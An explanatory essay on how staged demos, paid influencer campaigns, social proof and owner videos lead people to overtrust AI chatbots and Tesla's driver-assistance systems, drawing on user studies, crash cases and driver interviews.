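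In September 2026 Musk shared a clip in which Larry, a 98-year-old from New Mexico, said that he did not watch the road in his new Tesla. "I trust it 100%", he told the host from the car channel TFL, adding that it had made no mistakes so far and that he had "good odds". Musk reposted the clip with a heart emoji, and it passed 9 million views, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*. Joshua Brown's video, which Musk had promoted in 2016, showed only a success, whereas Larry's also showed a use of the car that goes against Tesla's own disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision".

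Reposting happy customers' stories is ordinary marketing, and these customers had shared theirs before Tesla or Musk did. But a driver who copies Larry may hit someone, which is a more serious risk than the disappointing dinner that is likely the worst result of a restaurant reposting a rave review.

A company can also be selective with figures that users collect. In January 2025 Musk praised FSD's recent improvement, and Fortune (2025) compared his praise with owners' reports gathered by TeslaFSDtracker.com. In city driving, the average distance between critical interventions had risen from 21 miles to 40. That is a large gain, but someone driving 30 city miles a day would still have had to prevent something serious about every 32 hours. The apparent gain on highways was larger, partly because the figures for the older version included builds from before Tesla replaced its highway software.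 Electrek called Musk's praise misleading for that reason.

### Paying creators

AI companies now pay people to demonstrate chatbots and coding assistants. Google and Microsoft have paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to a CNBC report summarized in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). This widely repeated figure came from a single unnamed person familiar with the deals, according to Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*. Megan Lieu, a data scientist with about 400,000 followers who has promoted Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said her campaigns usually pay $5,000 to $30,000, Crypto News Navigator reported.

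Sponsored posts usually show how to do a real task with the product. Even an honest demonstration can give viewers a poor idea of how reliable the product is, because the sponsor is paying for a task that works on camera. Payment also affects who makes the videos. Some creators turn the money down, including one who told CNBC he could not support something that would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. If skeptics refuse more often than enthusiasts, viewers of sponsored posts will hear mostly from enthusiasts, even if every creator believes what they say.

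Microsoft's campaign for its chatbot Copilot (a different product from GitHub Copilot) included professionally filmed videos with Brandon Edelman, who has 1.7 million followers. In one, he asks whether he would still have to pay his credit card bills if he died, and Copilot answers, "Yes, debts don't disappear", according to Fortune (2025). The short, confident answer suits a video, but it doesn't tell a worried family that in the United States the dead person's estate normally pays such debts, and relatives usually don't have to pay them out of their own money. A viewer who doesn't know this would think Copilot had answered well.

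In August 2026, OpenAI held its first brand trip for influencers, in upstate New York, according to *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires* (Coleman, 2026). About 30 creators stayed at a resort where rooms cost around $2,000 a night and learned about ChatGPT Work, a new product. OpenAI described the event as educational and as part of a wider effort to promote practical uses of its products through creators. It did not tell Business Insider whether it had paid the guests, covered their travel or lodging, or required them to post, according to ifeng's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026). Viewers therefore could not know how independent the resulting videos were.

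The trip also showed that a company can't always control what spreads. One guest's video had fewer than 15,000 plays early in the controversy, while two videos criticizing the event had more than 500,000 combined, according to Huxiu's *美国公众反AI情绪升温 达人为AI公司商单加价20%至30%* (2026). One agent said he might charge large AI companies 20 to 30 percent more than a creator's usual fee to cover the risk of a backlash. But most of the critics were angry about data centers and the environment, and people can dislike OpenAI for those reasons while still expecting too much of ChatGPT's answers.

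According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, more than 80 influencers on X have probably taken money to promote articles favorable to the AI industry, and most of their posts did not mention a sponsor. Those posts concerned AI policy, so they don't show how often creators hide payments for product demonstrations. Even if creators disclosed who paid for a video, viewers still wouldn't know how many attempts it took.

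### Staged and edited demonstrations

Companies also make their own demonstrations. A 2016 Tesla video opens with the statement that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and that the car is driving itself. It then shows a man with his hands on his knees as the car travels along local roads. In a 2022 deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had taken control during test runs. The video was still on Tesla's website when Magno complained about it in his 2024 email.

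In a demonstration video that Google edited in December 2023, its Gemini model appeared to hold a spoken conversation about live video. Google acknowledged that it had used still images and written prompts, and had shortened the delays and the answers. The video was evidence of some ability, since Gemini had produced answers to those prompts, but it gave a false impression of how fast the model was and how much help it needed.

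Critics also stage demonstrations. In 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign against FSD, released a video in which Teslas ran over child-sized dummies. The campaign's founder, Dan O'Dowd, heads a company that supplies software to the auto industry. Hetzner reported that Tesla's lawyers demanded that he take the video down and argued that the tests misrepresented the technology, and that the Dawn Project gave a sworn statement that FSD had been on. About a million people had seen the video by then.

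Musk also filmed a less polished demonstration, a drive with version 12 of FSD. About 20 minutes in, the car mistook another lane's green light for its own and started to drive through a red light, so Musk had to take over. His passenger said this version had "a slight regression with traffic lights". The video had more than 10 million views on X, according to Electrek, so one of the most widely seen demonstrations of FSD included a serious failure.

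## What viewers conclude from a demonstration

Someone who watches a chatbot interpret a blood test correctly may then trust it with other blood tests, drug interactions, or any medical question. Viewers guess where else a system will succeed based on which tasks seem similar to them, but those tasks may not be similar for the AI.

### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, express this guess as the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). It gives a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that AI model f will answer question x correctly, after the person has seen it answer a different question, x′. The effect of the demonstration is this belief minus the person's earlier belief, b(x | f). For example, if someone gives a chatbot a 60 percent chance of answering a question about metabolism correctly,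 then lowers the estimate to 45 percent after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong, the effect is −15 percentage points.

To measure the function, the researchers asked online survey participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed the participants how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimates. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects such as law, literature, arithmetic and logic puzzles. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments.

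For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 32 percent chance that a person would revise their estimate after a correct answer and a 46 percent chance after a wrong one. A correct answer about a television sitcom would have almost no effect on how people expected arithmetic questions to go. A correct answer to a basic question about color would not make them expect success at complex chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change their expectations.

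These results suggest that viewers don't simply treat one success as proof of general ability. However, the percentages measure how often beliefs change, not by how much. The participants also saw plain test questions, whereas a viewer who seeks out a video because it resembles their own work has already picked a task that seems related.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

When one person watches another succeed, it makes sense to consider how hard the task was. Suppose strong students solve 95 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while weak students solve 70 percent of easy problems and 5 percent of hard ones. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak expects the student to solve 82.5 percent of easy problems. If the student then solves a hard problem, the odds are 12 to 1 that the student is strong, and the teacher should expect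 the student to solve 93 percent of easy problems.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people judge AI's abilities as they would judge a person's, a habit the paper calls human projection. The test used 414 school mathematics problems, with the difficulty of each measured by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of the problems, compared with 67 percent for people, but its chance of solving a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. The 911 participants who predicted its performance still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Human difficulty affected their predictions about half as strongly as it affected another group's predictions about a randomly chosen person.

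Participants then learned how ChatGPT had done on one problem. Their expectations for other problems rose more when it had solved a problem that people find hard than when it had solved an easy one, and fell more when it had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one. People rarely post a video of a chatbot adding two small numbers. The successes they think are worth posting tend to be on harder problems, and viewers are likely to infer the most from those.

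ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment is about how people reason, and other research supports the same conclusion. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing contrary evidence. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

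### When a better model gives worse results

Users can lose the benefit of a more capable model if they misjudge where it works. Vafa and colleagues imagine a weaker model that can do only arithmetic, and a stronger model that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose each user has 10 questions of each kind. If users of the weaker model recognize its limits, they give it only the arithmetic and get 10 correct answers and no errors. Users of the stronger model may see it succeed at multivariable calculus, assume it can do all three kinds, and get 20 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. They are still better off with the stronger model if a wrong answer does less harm than a correct one does good, but worse off if it does more.

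The researchers also looked for this effect in eight real models by combining each model's answers with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. They scored how well the expectations matched the answers, giving more weight to wrong answers for more cautious users. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For users who want to be 99 percent sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392.

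This reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the gap is only 0.013 and the researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99 percent level, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong, and getting fewer wrong does not improve a model's score. People would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 percent chance on the questions they failed. GPT-4's failures were slightly harder to foresee, but there were fewer of them. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such test questions, so the specific failures are out of date, but the general problem remains wherever a model's successes make people confident about tasks it can't do.

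### Finding the reliable regions

Researchers describe an AI system's ability as jagged when it succeeds at one task and fails at another that looks similar or easier. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) describes a system that has mastered some tasks and works out answers to others from the nearest ones it knows. Its answers are less reliable where the mastered tasks are further apart, and users can't see which tasks it has mastered.

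Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long spans, so the average span beneath them is 6.8 meters (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 meters would wrongly think the bridge safe after reading the engineer's figure of 5 meters. In Gans's full model, pylons stand at random points, and the span a user lands on is on average twice the average length.

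The model also gives the expected error at each point, which is the product of the distances to the two nearest pylons divided by the length of the span. One meter from a pylon, the expected error is 0.5 on a 2-meter span (1 × 1 / 2) and 0.875 on an 8-meter span (1 × 7 / 8). It rises to 2 in the middle of the longer span. A viewer of a successful demonstration may know where one pylon is but not how far away the next one is, so their own task could look close to the demonstrated one and still be much riskier than they think.

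Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The average span beneath a walker's feet falls to 3.4 meters, so the person who could tolerate 6 meters can now cross. But the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on the longer spans, which is why a much better model can still surprise its users. A user who can see the pylons benefits even from a bridge too dangerous to cross blind, because they can use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

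Gans shows that people are slow to learn which tasks an AI system handles reliably when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly from one task to the next. A user community could in principle learn this much faster than one person, because its members try many more tasks. But if members share only their successes, viewers don't learn where the system fails. Gans's model may also exaggerate the danger for ordinary users, since it assumes that their tasks are spread evenly across the range of possible tasks. If developers work hardest on the most common tasks, most people will use the system where it is reliable more often than the model implies.

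### How visible errors change use

A demonstration can also include failures. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The rules gave them a financial reason to bid what they thought that chance was worth, so someone who thought the tool had an 80 percent chance of success, and who didn't mind risk, should bid $0.40.

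| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that would match the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More failures led to lower bids, but the bids fell by only 6 cents, while the success rates justified a fall of 20 cents. Participants in every group also bid less than the success rates justified, which is the opposite of overconfidence. They may have disliked the risk, or doubted that they could describe the diagrams well enough, since success now depended on their own instructions.

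Based on human projection, Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones. Participants who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid $0.25, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result doesn't rule out a real difference of about 3 cents, which would be as large as the effect of seeing three failures instead of one. In a questionnaire, participants who had seen failures on simple diagrams expected AI to be slightly less useful. The kind of failure may thus affect people's opinion of AI without a noticeable effect on their behavior.

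The researchers suggest that people may accept odd errors as long as they can see the pattern. Nobody is confused, for example, that a calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In an exploratory analysis, failures on simple diagrams seemed to matter more to participants who rarely or never read or watched content about AI. Perhaps people who follow such content have already learned to expect strange mistakes. That would be a useful effect of user communities, but the researchers did not set out to test it.

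### Other people's use as evidence

Viewers also notice how many other people use a system. Social proof means taking other people's use or approval of something as evidence that it is good, and it can affect choices even when people have better evidence. In *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (2024), 254 people forecast stock prices and chose whether their own forecasts or an algorithm's would determine their bonus. All of them learned that the algorithm had previously come within 10 percent of the actual price in 6 cases out of 10. Of the half who also learned that a majority of earlier participants had used it, 65 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 52 percent of the half who learned that only a minority had.

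Both statements were true. The researchers had run a pilot with 29 people and divided them by how much they liked dealing with technology. In one half, 36 percent had used the algorithm, and in the other, 71 percent had. Each figure described only about 14 people and gave no new information about accuracy, yet the choice of which one to report changed people's behavior by 13 percentage points. Following the majority was a good idea here, because the algorithm's average error was 9 percent, compared with 19 percent for people who relied on themselves. But the same information could equally have persuaded people to use a bad algorithm.

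In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), people solved mazes against the clock and could pay for help from an imperfect algorithm. Telling them that others had used the algorithm increased adoption more than telling them how accurate it was. It also improved engagement and performance, whereas people who adopted the algorithm without any information were less attentive and did worse.

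Peers can also reduce reliance on AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) showed some of its 428 participants both an AI's advice and other people's judgments on the same cases. These participants followed the AI less than those who saw no peer judgments, and the more their peers disagreed with it, the less they followed it. Their reliance fell whether the AI was right or wrong, so they became more skeptical without getting better at spotting its errors. A forum reply disputing a particular answer may therefore have a very different effect from a post announcing that millions of people use the chatbot.

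### Expecting help from an AI that isn't there

Some experimenters have isolated the effect of expectations by telling people about an AI that did not exist. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants believed that an AI was analyzing their webcam image to choose word puzzles that suited them. They rated their performance more highly than people who expected no such help, but what people were told about the system had no significant effect on how many errors they made.

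Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found that people expected to do better with an AI even when they were told it would make them do worse. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Some had read that an AI would adjust the pace and improve their performance, and others that it would worsen their performance and increase their stress. On average, participants estimated that they would get, or had got, about 13 more letters right out of 200 when the AI was supposedly on. They actually got between one and two more, and responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611. In an online follow-up with 90 people, those who had to show they understood the negative description no longer expected to get more letters right, but they still expected to be faster.

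In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), people expected to do better with an ordinary computer mouse when they were told AI was assisting them. The 28 participants clicked on targets with the mouse alone, with "predictive AI" that would supposedly smooth their movements, and with an AI that supposedly read signals from their body. Before each round, they rated how well they expected to do compared with the other versions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each of the fake AIs. Their speed and accuracy hardly changed, and their ratings of effort and usability showed no consistent change. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

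The mouse's predictive AI did not exist, but in interviews participants still described the mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a trick. Any of them could have posted an honest recommendation of the feature. A user's sincere praise is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds when the user has felt the benefit but not measured it.

What people hear about a chatbot can affect how they experience it. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, told people that the chatbot they were about to use had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Everyone used the same chatbot. Those who perceived a caring motive rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model. Users and the chatbot also reinforced the initial belief as they talked. Someone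 who expects warmth may write warmly and get a warm reply, which seems to confirm what they expected.

### The missing experiment

Viewers who think more highly of a system after a demonstration will not necessarily rely on it more. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI support, the correlation between people's stated trust in the AI and their tendency to follow its advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) studied more than 1,100 online workers and found that beliefs about how well AI and humans do a task affected whether people heeded advice. Those who heeded it used advice from AI and from humans in similar ways. A demonstration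 might therefore matter most by getting people to take the system's answers seriously at all.

No published experiment appears to have shown people real users' videos or posts about an AI system and then measured how much they rely on it. This leaves a causal gap in the argument that communities spread overconfidence. *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022) comes close. Its participants watched either eight YouTube clips of automated cars handling a dangerous situation or a video of one crashing into an overturned truck. But the researchers replaced the original sound with their own commentary, and they studied trust and emotions rather than what people did in a car.

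The experiments on social proof and imaginary AIs show that a sentence or two can change people's expectations of a system, and sometimes their choices, even when the system stays the same. But real viewers choose what to watch, see many posts over months, and read comments that may contradict the video. A direct test would randomly assign new users to watch popular clips, a complete record of attempts, or nothing, and then count how often they check the system's work.

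### What first-hand use corrects

Once people use a system, their own results can replace what they learned from others, and practice seems to prepare them for this better than video. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), some participants practiced interactively or in virtual reality, some watched a video, and others had no preparation. After the car's first failure, those who had practiced reported more trust than the other two groups, and their trust did not change significantly by the last failure. The researchers see this as a sign of better calibration, but trust can also stay steady at too high a level, so the ratings alone don't show whether it was well calibrated.

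Even plenty of experience may not correct a wrong idea about which problems a system handles well. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 choices between a human and an AI, and told them after each choice whether the one they had picked succeeded. The AI succeeded on 66 percent of problems, both those that people find easy and those they find hard, while the human succeeded on 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones. At the end, participants assigned ten problems of each type to the human or the AI. The best plan was to give the AI only the hard ones, for an average of 14.4 successes, compared with 13.2 for giving it everything.

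When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants gave it every problem, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". The researchers had chosen the success rates to encourage people to hand over every problem, and doing so lost them little more than one success in 20. Still, participants kept making this mistake even though the problems were color-coded by type and the feedback was immediate and always correct, which is more help than most users get.

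Rare errors slow learning further. Suppose that a coding agent does serious damage in either 1 task in 100 or 1 task in 1,000, and that videos have convinced a new user that the lower rate is nine times as likely as the higher one. If the first 49 tasks go well, the odds in favor of the lower rate rise from 9 to 1 to about 14 to 1. If the agent then does serious damage on the 50th task, a user who reasons perfectly will still give the lower rate a 58 percent chance of being right. A user who had not seen the videos and began with even odds would now give the higher rate an 87 percent chance.

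More experience may not help when errors are hard to notice. A user who notices only a quarter of a chatbot's mistakes will see 5 in 100 answers when there are actually 20, and will grow more certain of the wrong number with each month of use. Checking habits can make this worse. Qi and Wang cite a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because they verify its work selectively and explore too little.

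*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it can be to notice through use that an AI is overconfident. Participants guessed which city a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. In one group, the AI claimed an average confidence of 80 percent. Only 11 of the 42 people in that group recognized that it was overconfident, and the group followed its wrong advice more often than people whose AI claimed 70 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants after each practice task whether the answer was correct, and also told them that the AI was overconfident. This time, 31 of 42 recognized it.

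However, participants overcorrected. Learning that the AI's confidence was exaggerated gave them reason to discount that confidence, but they also trusted its predictions less, even though 70 percent were still right. They rejected more of its good advice, so the human-AI teams did no better overall.

A strange failure can put people off a chatbot more than an ordinary one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot that is usually very helpful. Some answers were understandable mistakes, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were odd, such as answering that question with advice about baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but the odd answers reduced trust in Dewey much more. Afterwards, 39 percent of the parents who had seen odd answers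 chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who had seen understandable ones. Only 1.3 percent and 3.3 percent, respectively, went on to use Dewey. A screenshot of a ridiculous answer could therefore drive people away from a good chatbot even if they would have forgiven a more ordinary mistake.

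## Driver-assistance videos and owners' groups

Tesla owners began posting videos of themselves with their hands off the wheel within days of the October 2015 wireless update that enabled Autopilot in Model S sedans. A week after the update, MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) described YouTube videos of drivers testing how far the car would go by itself on highways, country lanes and suburban streets. One driver had ignored warnings until the car swerved across a double yellow line toward an oncoming vehicle. He wrote that "a devastating head-on collision would have occurred" if he had not jerked the wheel back. Tesla said that it had explained the feature in release notes, emails and an updated owner's manual, and that drivers had to stay in control.

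By 2021 such videos had become entertainment. AFP's *‘Idiots will be idiots’* describes a TikTok clip of three young men dancing in the seats of a Tesla, with beers nearby, as it travels down a highway at 65 miles per hour with nobody behind the wheel. The clip received nearly 2 million likes and 105,000 shares.

Some of the footage comes from bystanders. In August 2025, people in slow traffic in Oakland, California, filmed a woman who seemed to be dozing on a pillow behind the wheel of a moving Tesla, according to The Star's *Sleeping at 104.6kph?* (2025). Many owners also film themselves. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of drivers sleeping, playing video games with a controller, watching live television and typing on a laptop while FSD drove. Lambert argues that owners used to hide such behavior and now post it for attention.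 A driver interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues in 2022 fits his account of the earlier attitude. The driver had nodded off on long highway drives and was "a little embarrassed to tell people", who raised their eyebrows.

In September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on videos of people who appear to be asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla. He cited an NBC News report that had found 43 such videos, 17 of them from 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*). NBC also found 13 cases in which drivers were fined for dangerous use of the driver-assistance system (Darth Sahara, 2026, *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом*).

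These counts don't show how common sleeping at the wheel is. About 3.2 million Teslas in the United States have FSD. A sleeping driver is counted only if somebody films the car and posts the footage, and a journalist finds it. The 17 videos from 2026 could reflect more sleeping drivers, more cars with FSD, or more willingness to post.

Drivers also share ways to defeat driver monitoring, the sensors and alerts that check whether the driver is paying attention. These posts may do more harm than ordinary boasting because they teach viewers to avoid warnings that even someone who believes the car can drive itself would otherwise get.

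### What a clip leaves out

A genuine clip of a sleeping driver shows that the car drove unsupervised for as long as the clip lasts. At 65 miles per hour, 30 seconds of video covers a little over half a mile. If a car needed help once every 100 miles, about 99.5 percent of such clips would show no need for help. The viewer usually can't tell how familiar the route was, how many trips the owner filmed, or whether the driver had to take control a minute later. A driver who crashes while asleep is also unlikely to post a video of the trip.

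Viewers sometimes can't tell which system was on. Carscoops describes a clip in which both people in the front of a Model 3 seem to be asleep on a California highway, and notes that the clip doesn't show whether the car was using Autopilot, FSD or neither.

Some videos of drivers sleeping may be staged. A nurse posted a video of herself slumped in her seat, with a caption thanking her "self-driving Tesla" for getting her home after a night shift. InsideEVs' *‘Tessie Always Got My Back’* noted from the position of her arm that she appeared to be filming herself, so she was probably awake. Other clips under the #TeslaFSD tag are jokes or staged, according to InsideEVs' *Is It Safe To Apply Makeup*. A viewer who takes a staged nap for a real one may conclude that napping is safe, even though the driver never slept.

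Such footage also doesn't show what the law allows. No general rule in the United States allows drivers to sleep while a Level 2 system is on, and police have stopped and cited drivers who were allegedly doing so, according to InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla*. States apply their own laws on inattentive or reckless driving. Elon Musk has promoted the idea of texting while FSD drives, but Fortune (2025) reported that texting at the wheel is illegal in every state except Montana.

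### What Tesla drivers told researchers

Interviews reveal more than clips about what drivers do when nobody is filming. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers over Zoom between February and June 2022, for 78 minutes on average. They recruited them through Discord, Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and two Tesla forums. The drivers' average age was 43, 91 percent were men and 30 percent were engineers. All of them had Autopilot, and 82 percent also had FSD Beta.

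The researchers asked drivers to describe their experience with each system and where they kept their eyes, hands and feet. They sorted the answers into themes, counting each driver once per theme.

| What drivers described | Drivers, with Autopilot | Drivers, with FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Driving took less mental or physical work | 73 | – |
| Driving took more work | – | 25 |
| Driving was less stressful | 33 | – |
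| Driving was more stressful | – | 19 |
| Keeping only one hand on the wheel | 63 | 31 |
| Using the system on roads or in conditions it was not designed for | 48 | – |
| Complacency: taking their eyes off the road and failing to monitor the system | 46 | – |
| Overreliance, for example when tired, distracted or impaired | 22 | – |
| Driving hands-free for longer than the system allows | 21 | 2 |
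| Letting their mind wander or nodding off | 15 | – |

A dash means the study gives no count. The numbers are probably too low for this group, since drivers may have done things they didn't mention.

Some of the behavior was extreme. One driver went 44 miles on Autopilot "without looking up", or about 40 minutes at highway speed. Another worked on a laptop along an empty country road and noticed a small town's lower speed limit only when a police officer pulled them over. A third said that Autopilot "really does come in handy" after "a few too many drinks".

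The same community talked about FSD Beta very differently from Autopilot. Drivers compared Beta to a "drunk toddler" and a student driver, and described using it as babysitting. One driver estimated their attention at 80 percent of normal with Autopilot and "like 200%" with Beta. Because most participants had both systems, the contrast can't be just a matter of some drivers being more careful than others.

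Nordhoff and colleagues attribute the complacency to Autopilot's consistently good performance, which gave drivers a false sense of safety. Beta's frequent mistakes kept them alert. Other differences may have contributed. Drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months on average and Beta for only 8, so they had less time to relax with Beta. They also used Beta on more complicated roads, and Tesla had emailed Beta users an explicit warning not to become complacent.

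If performance is the main reason for complacency, improving a system can make its users less careful. A version of FSD that drives through cities as smoothly as Autopilot drove on highways in 2022 would encourage the same complacency around pedestrians and cross traffic. The videos from 2026 are consistent with this, but nobody has repeated the interviews with current drivers.

The researchers expected the early adopters in their sample to be more enthusiastic about the technology than other drivers, and possibly more willing to take risks, so 46 out of 103 is not an estimate for all Tesla owners. Because recruitment focused on online communities, the study also had no comparison group of owners outside them, so it can't show whether taking part in a community made anyone less careful.

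### Owners of three brands

Overconfidence extends beyond Tesla owners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems, none of which can safely replace a driver. Its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53 percent of Cadillac Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Tesla Autopilot and 12 percent for ProPILOT Assist, which Nissan and Infiniti sell.

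With 200 owners in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 10 percentage points. The gap between Cadillac and Tesla owners is barely larger than that, but the gap between either group and the ProPILOT owners is far too large to be due to chance.

IIHS thinks design and marketing probably contributed. Cadillac built Super Cruise for hands-free driving, with a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road, and its TV commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The name Autopilot recalls the systems that fly airliners, while the "Assist" in ProPILOT Assist suggests a helper. The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were about evenly split, and most Super Cruise owners were over 50.

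About 40 percent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. This is called a lockout, and it is the penalty for repeatedly ignoring warnings. Some users had confused a brief suspension with a lockout, but many had probably ignored warnings often enough to lose the system for a while.

All the misuse videos described above show Teslas, yet Cadillac owners were at least as likely to treat their cars as self-driving. Famous videos therefore don't seem necessary for this kind of overconfidence. But the survey didn't cover what owners had watched, so Cadillac owners may have learned from videos too.

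### How much the videos contribute

Owners' videos, product names, advertising and good everyday performance all encourage overconfidence in driver assistance, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the videos. But drivers were already letting go of the wheel in October 2015, when Autopilot was only days old, so they can't have picked up the habit from years of Autopilot clips. For some of them, the name, Tesla's publicity or curiosity must have been enough. Alain Kornhauser, who directed Princeton's transportation program, told MIT Technology Review at the time that Tesla might have "hyped Autopilot a little bit too much".

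Some drivers behave dangerously even without automation or the influence of videos. One driver who read emails and presentations while using Autopilot told Nordhoff and colleagues about reading an entire *Wall Street Journal* on a phone while driving a Honda Civic. Some people also fall asleep in Teslas by accident rather than to show off. A full-time Uber driver from Wyoming said he had dozed off with FSD on during the long drive home after work, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (2026).

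The car itself can also encourage overreliance. In *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), published by his office, Raja Krishnamoorthi complained about a message that Tesla reportedly began showing to drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". The message recommends a system that needs supervision to a driver whose drowsiness makes them worse at supervising it.

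The best evidence that users pass on dangerous ideas concerns alcohol. The TikTok clip from 2021 presented the Tesla as the "designated driver". When a Houston woman filmed herself putting on makeup while Full Self-Driving (FSD) drove, one reaction was "The Tesla will be our DD", according to InsideEVs' *'Can't Wait For You To Give Me a Ride In Your Tessie'* (2025). The repetition doesn't prove that users copied one another, since people can think of the idea themselves, and some were surely joking. But according to Electrek, a guest on a YouTube show described his own use of the system and then told the host, who was known for heavy drinking, to consider getting a Tesla with FSD. The guest called the system Autopilot, though his description fitted FSD. It is unknown whether the host or any viewer took the advice.

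The evidence suggests that videos do more to give drivers ideas of what to try than to keep them complacent for months. A driver can get the idea of napping or gaming at the wheel from a clip, then keep doing it because hundreds of miles pass without incident. This is an inference from interviews and anecdotes.

### Crashes after drivers posted videos

At least two drivers who had posted videos of their Teslas later died when the cars crashed. Investigators did not establish that videos had caused either crash.

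Joshua Brown, whose video Musk promoted in 2016, died when his car hit a truck crossing a Florida highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that the truck driver had failed to yield and that Brown had not reacted because he relied too heavily on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

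In May 2021 a 35-year-old man died in Fontana, California, when his Tesla hit an overturned truck on a freeway. The Associated Press reported that he appeared to have posted videos of himself riding with his hands off the wheel. The California Highway Patrol first said that Autopilot had been on, then withdrew the statement and said it had not reached a final conclusion. The videos were filmed on other days, so they suggest but don't prove that his hands were off the wheel when he crashed.

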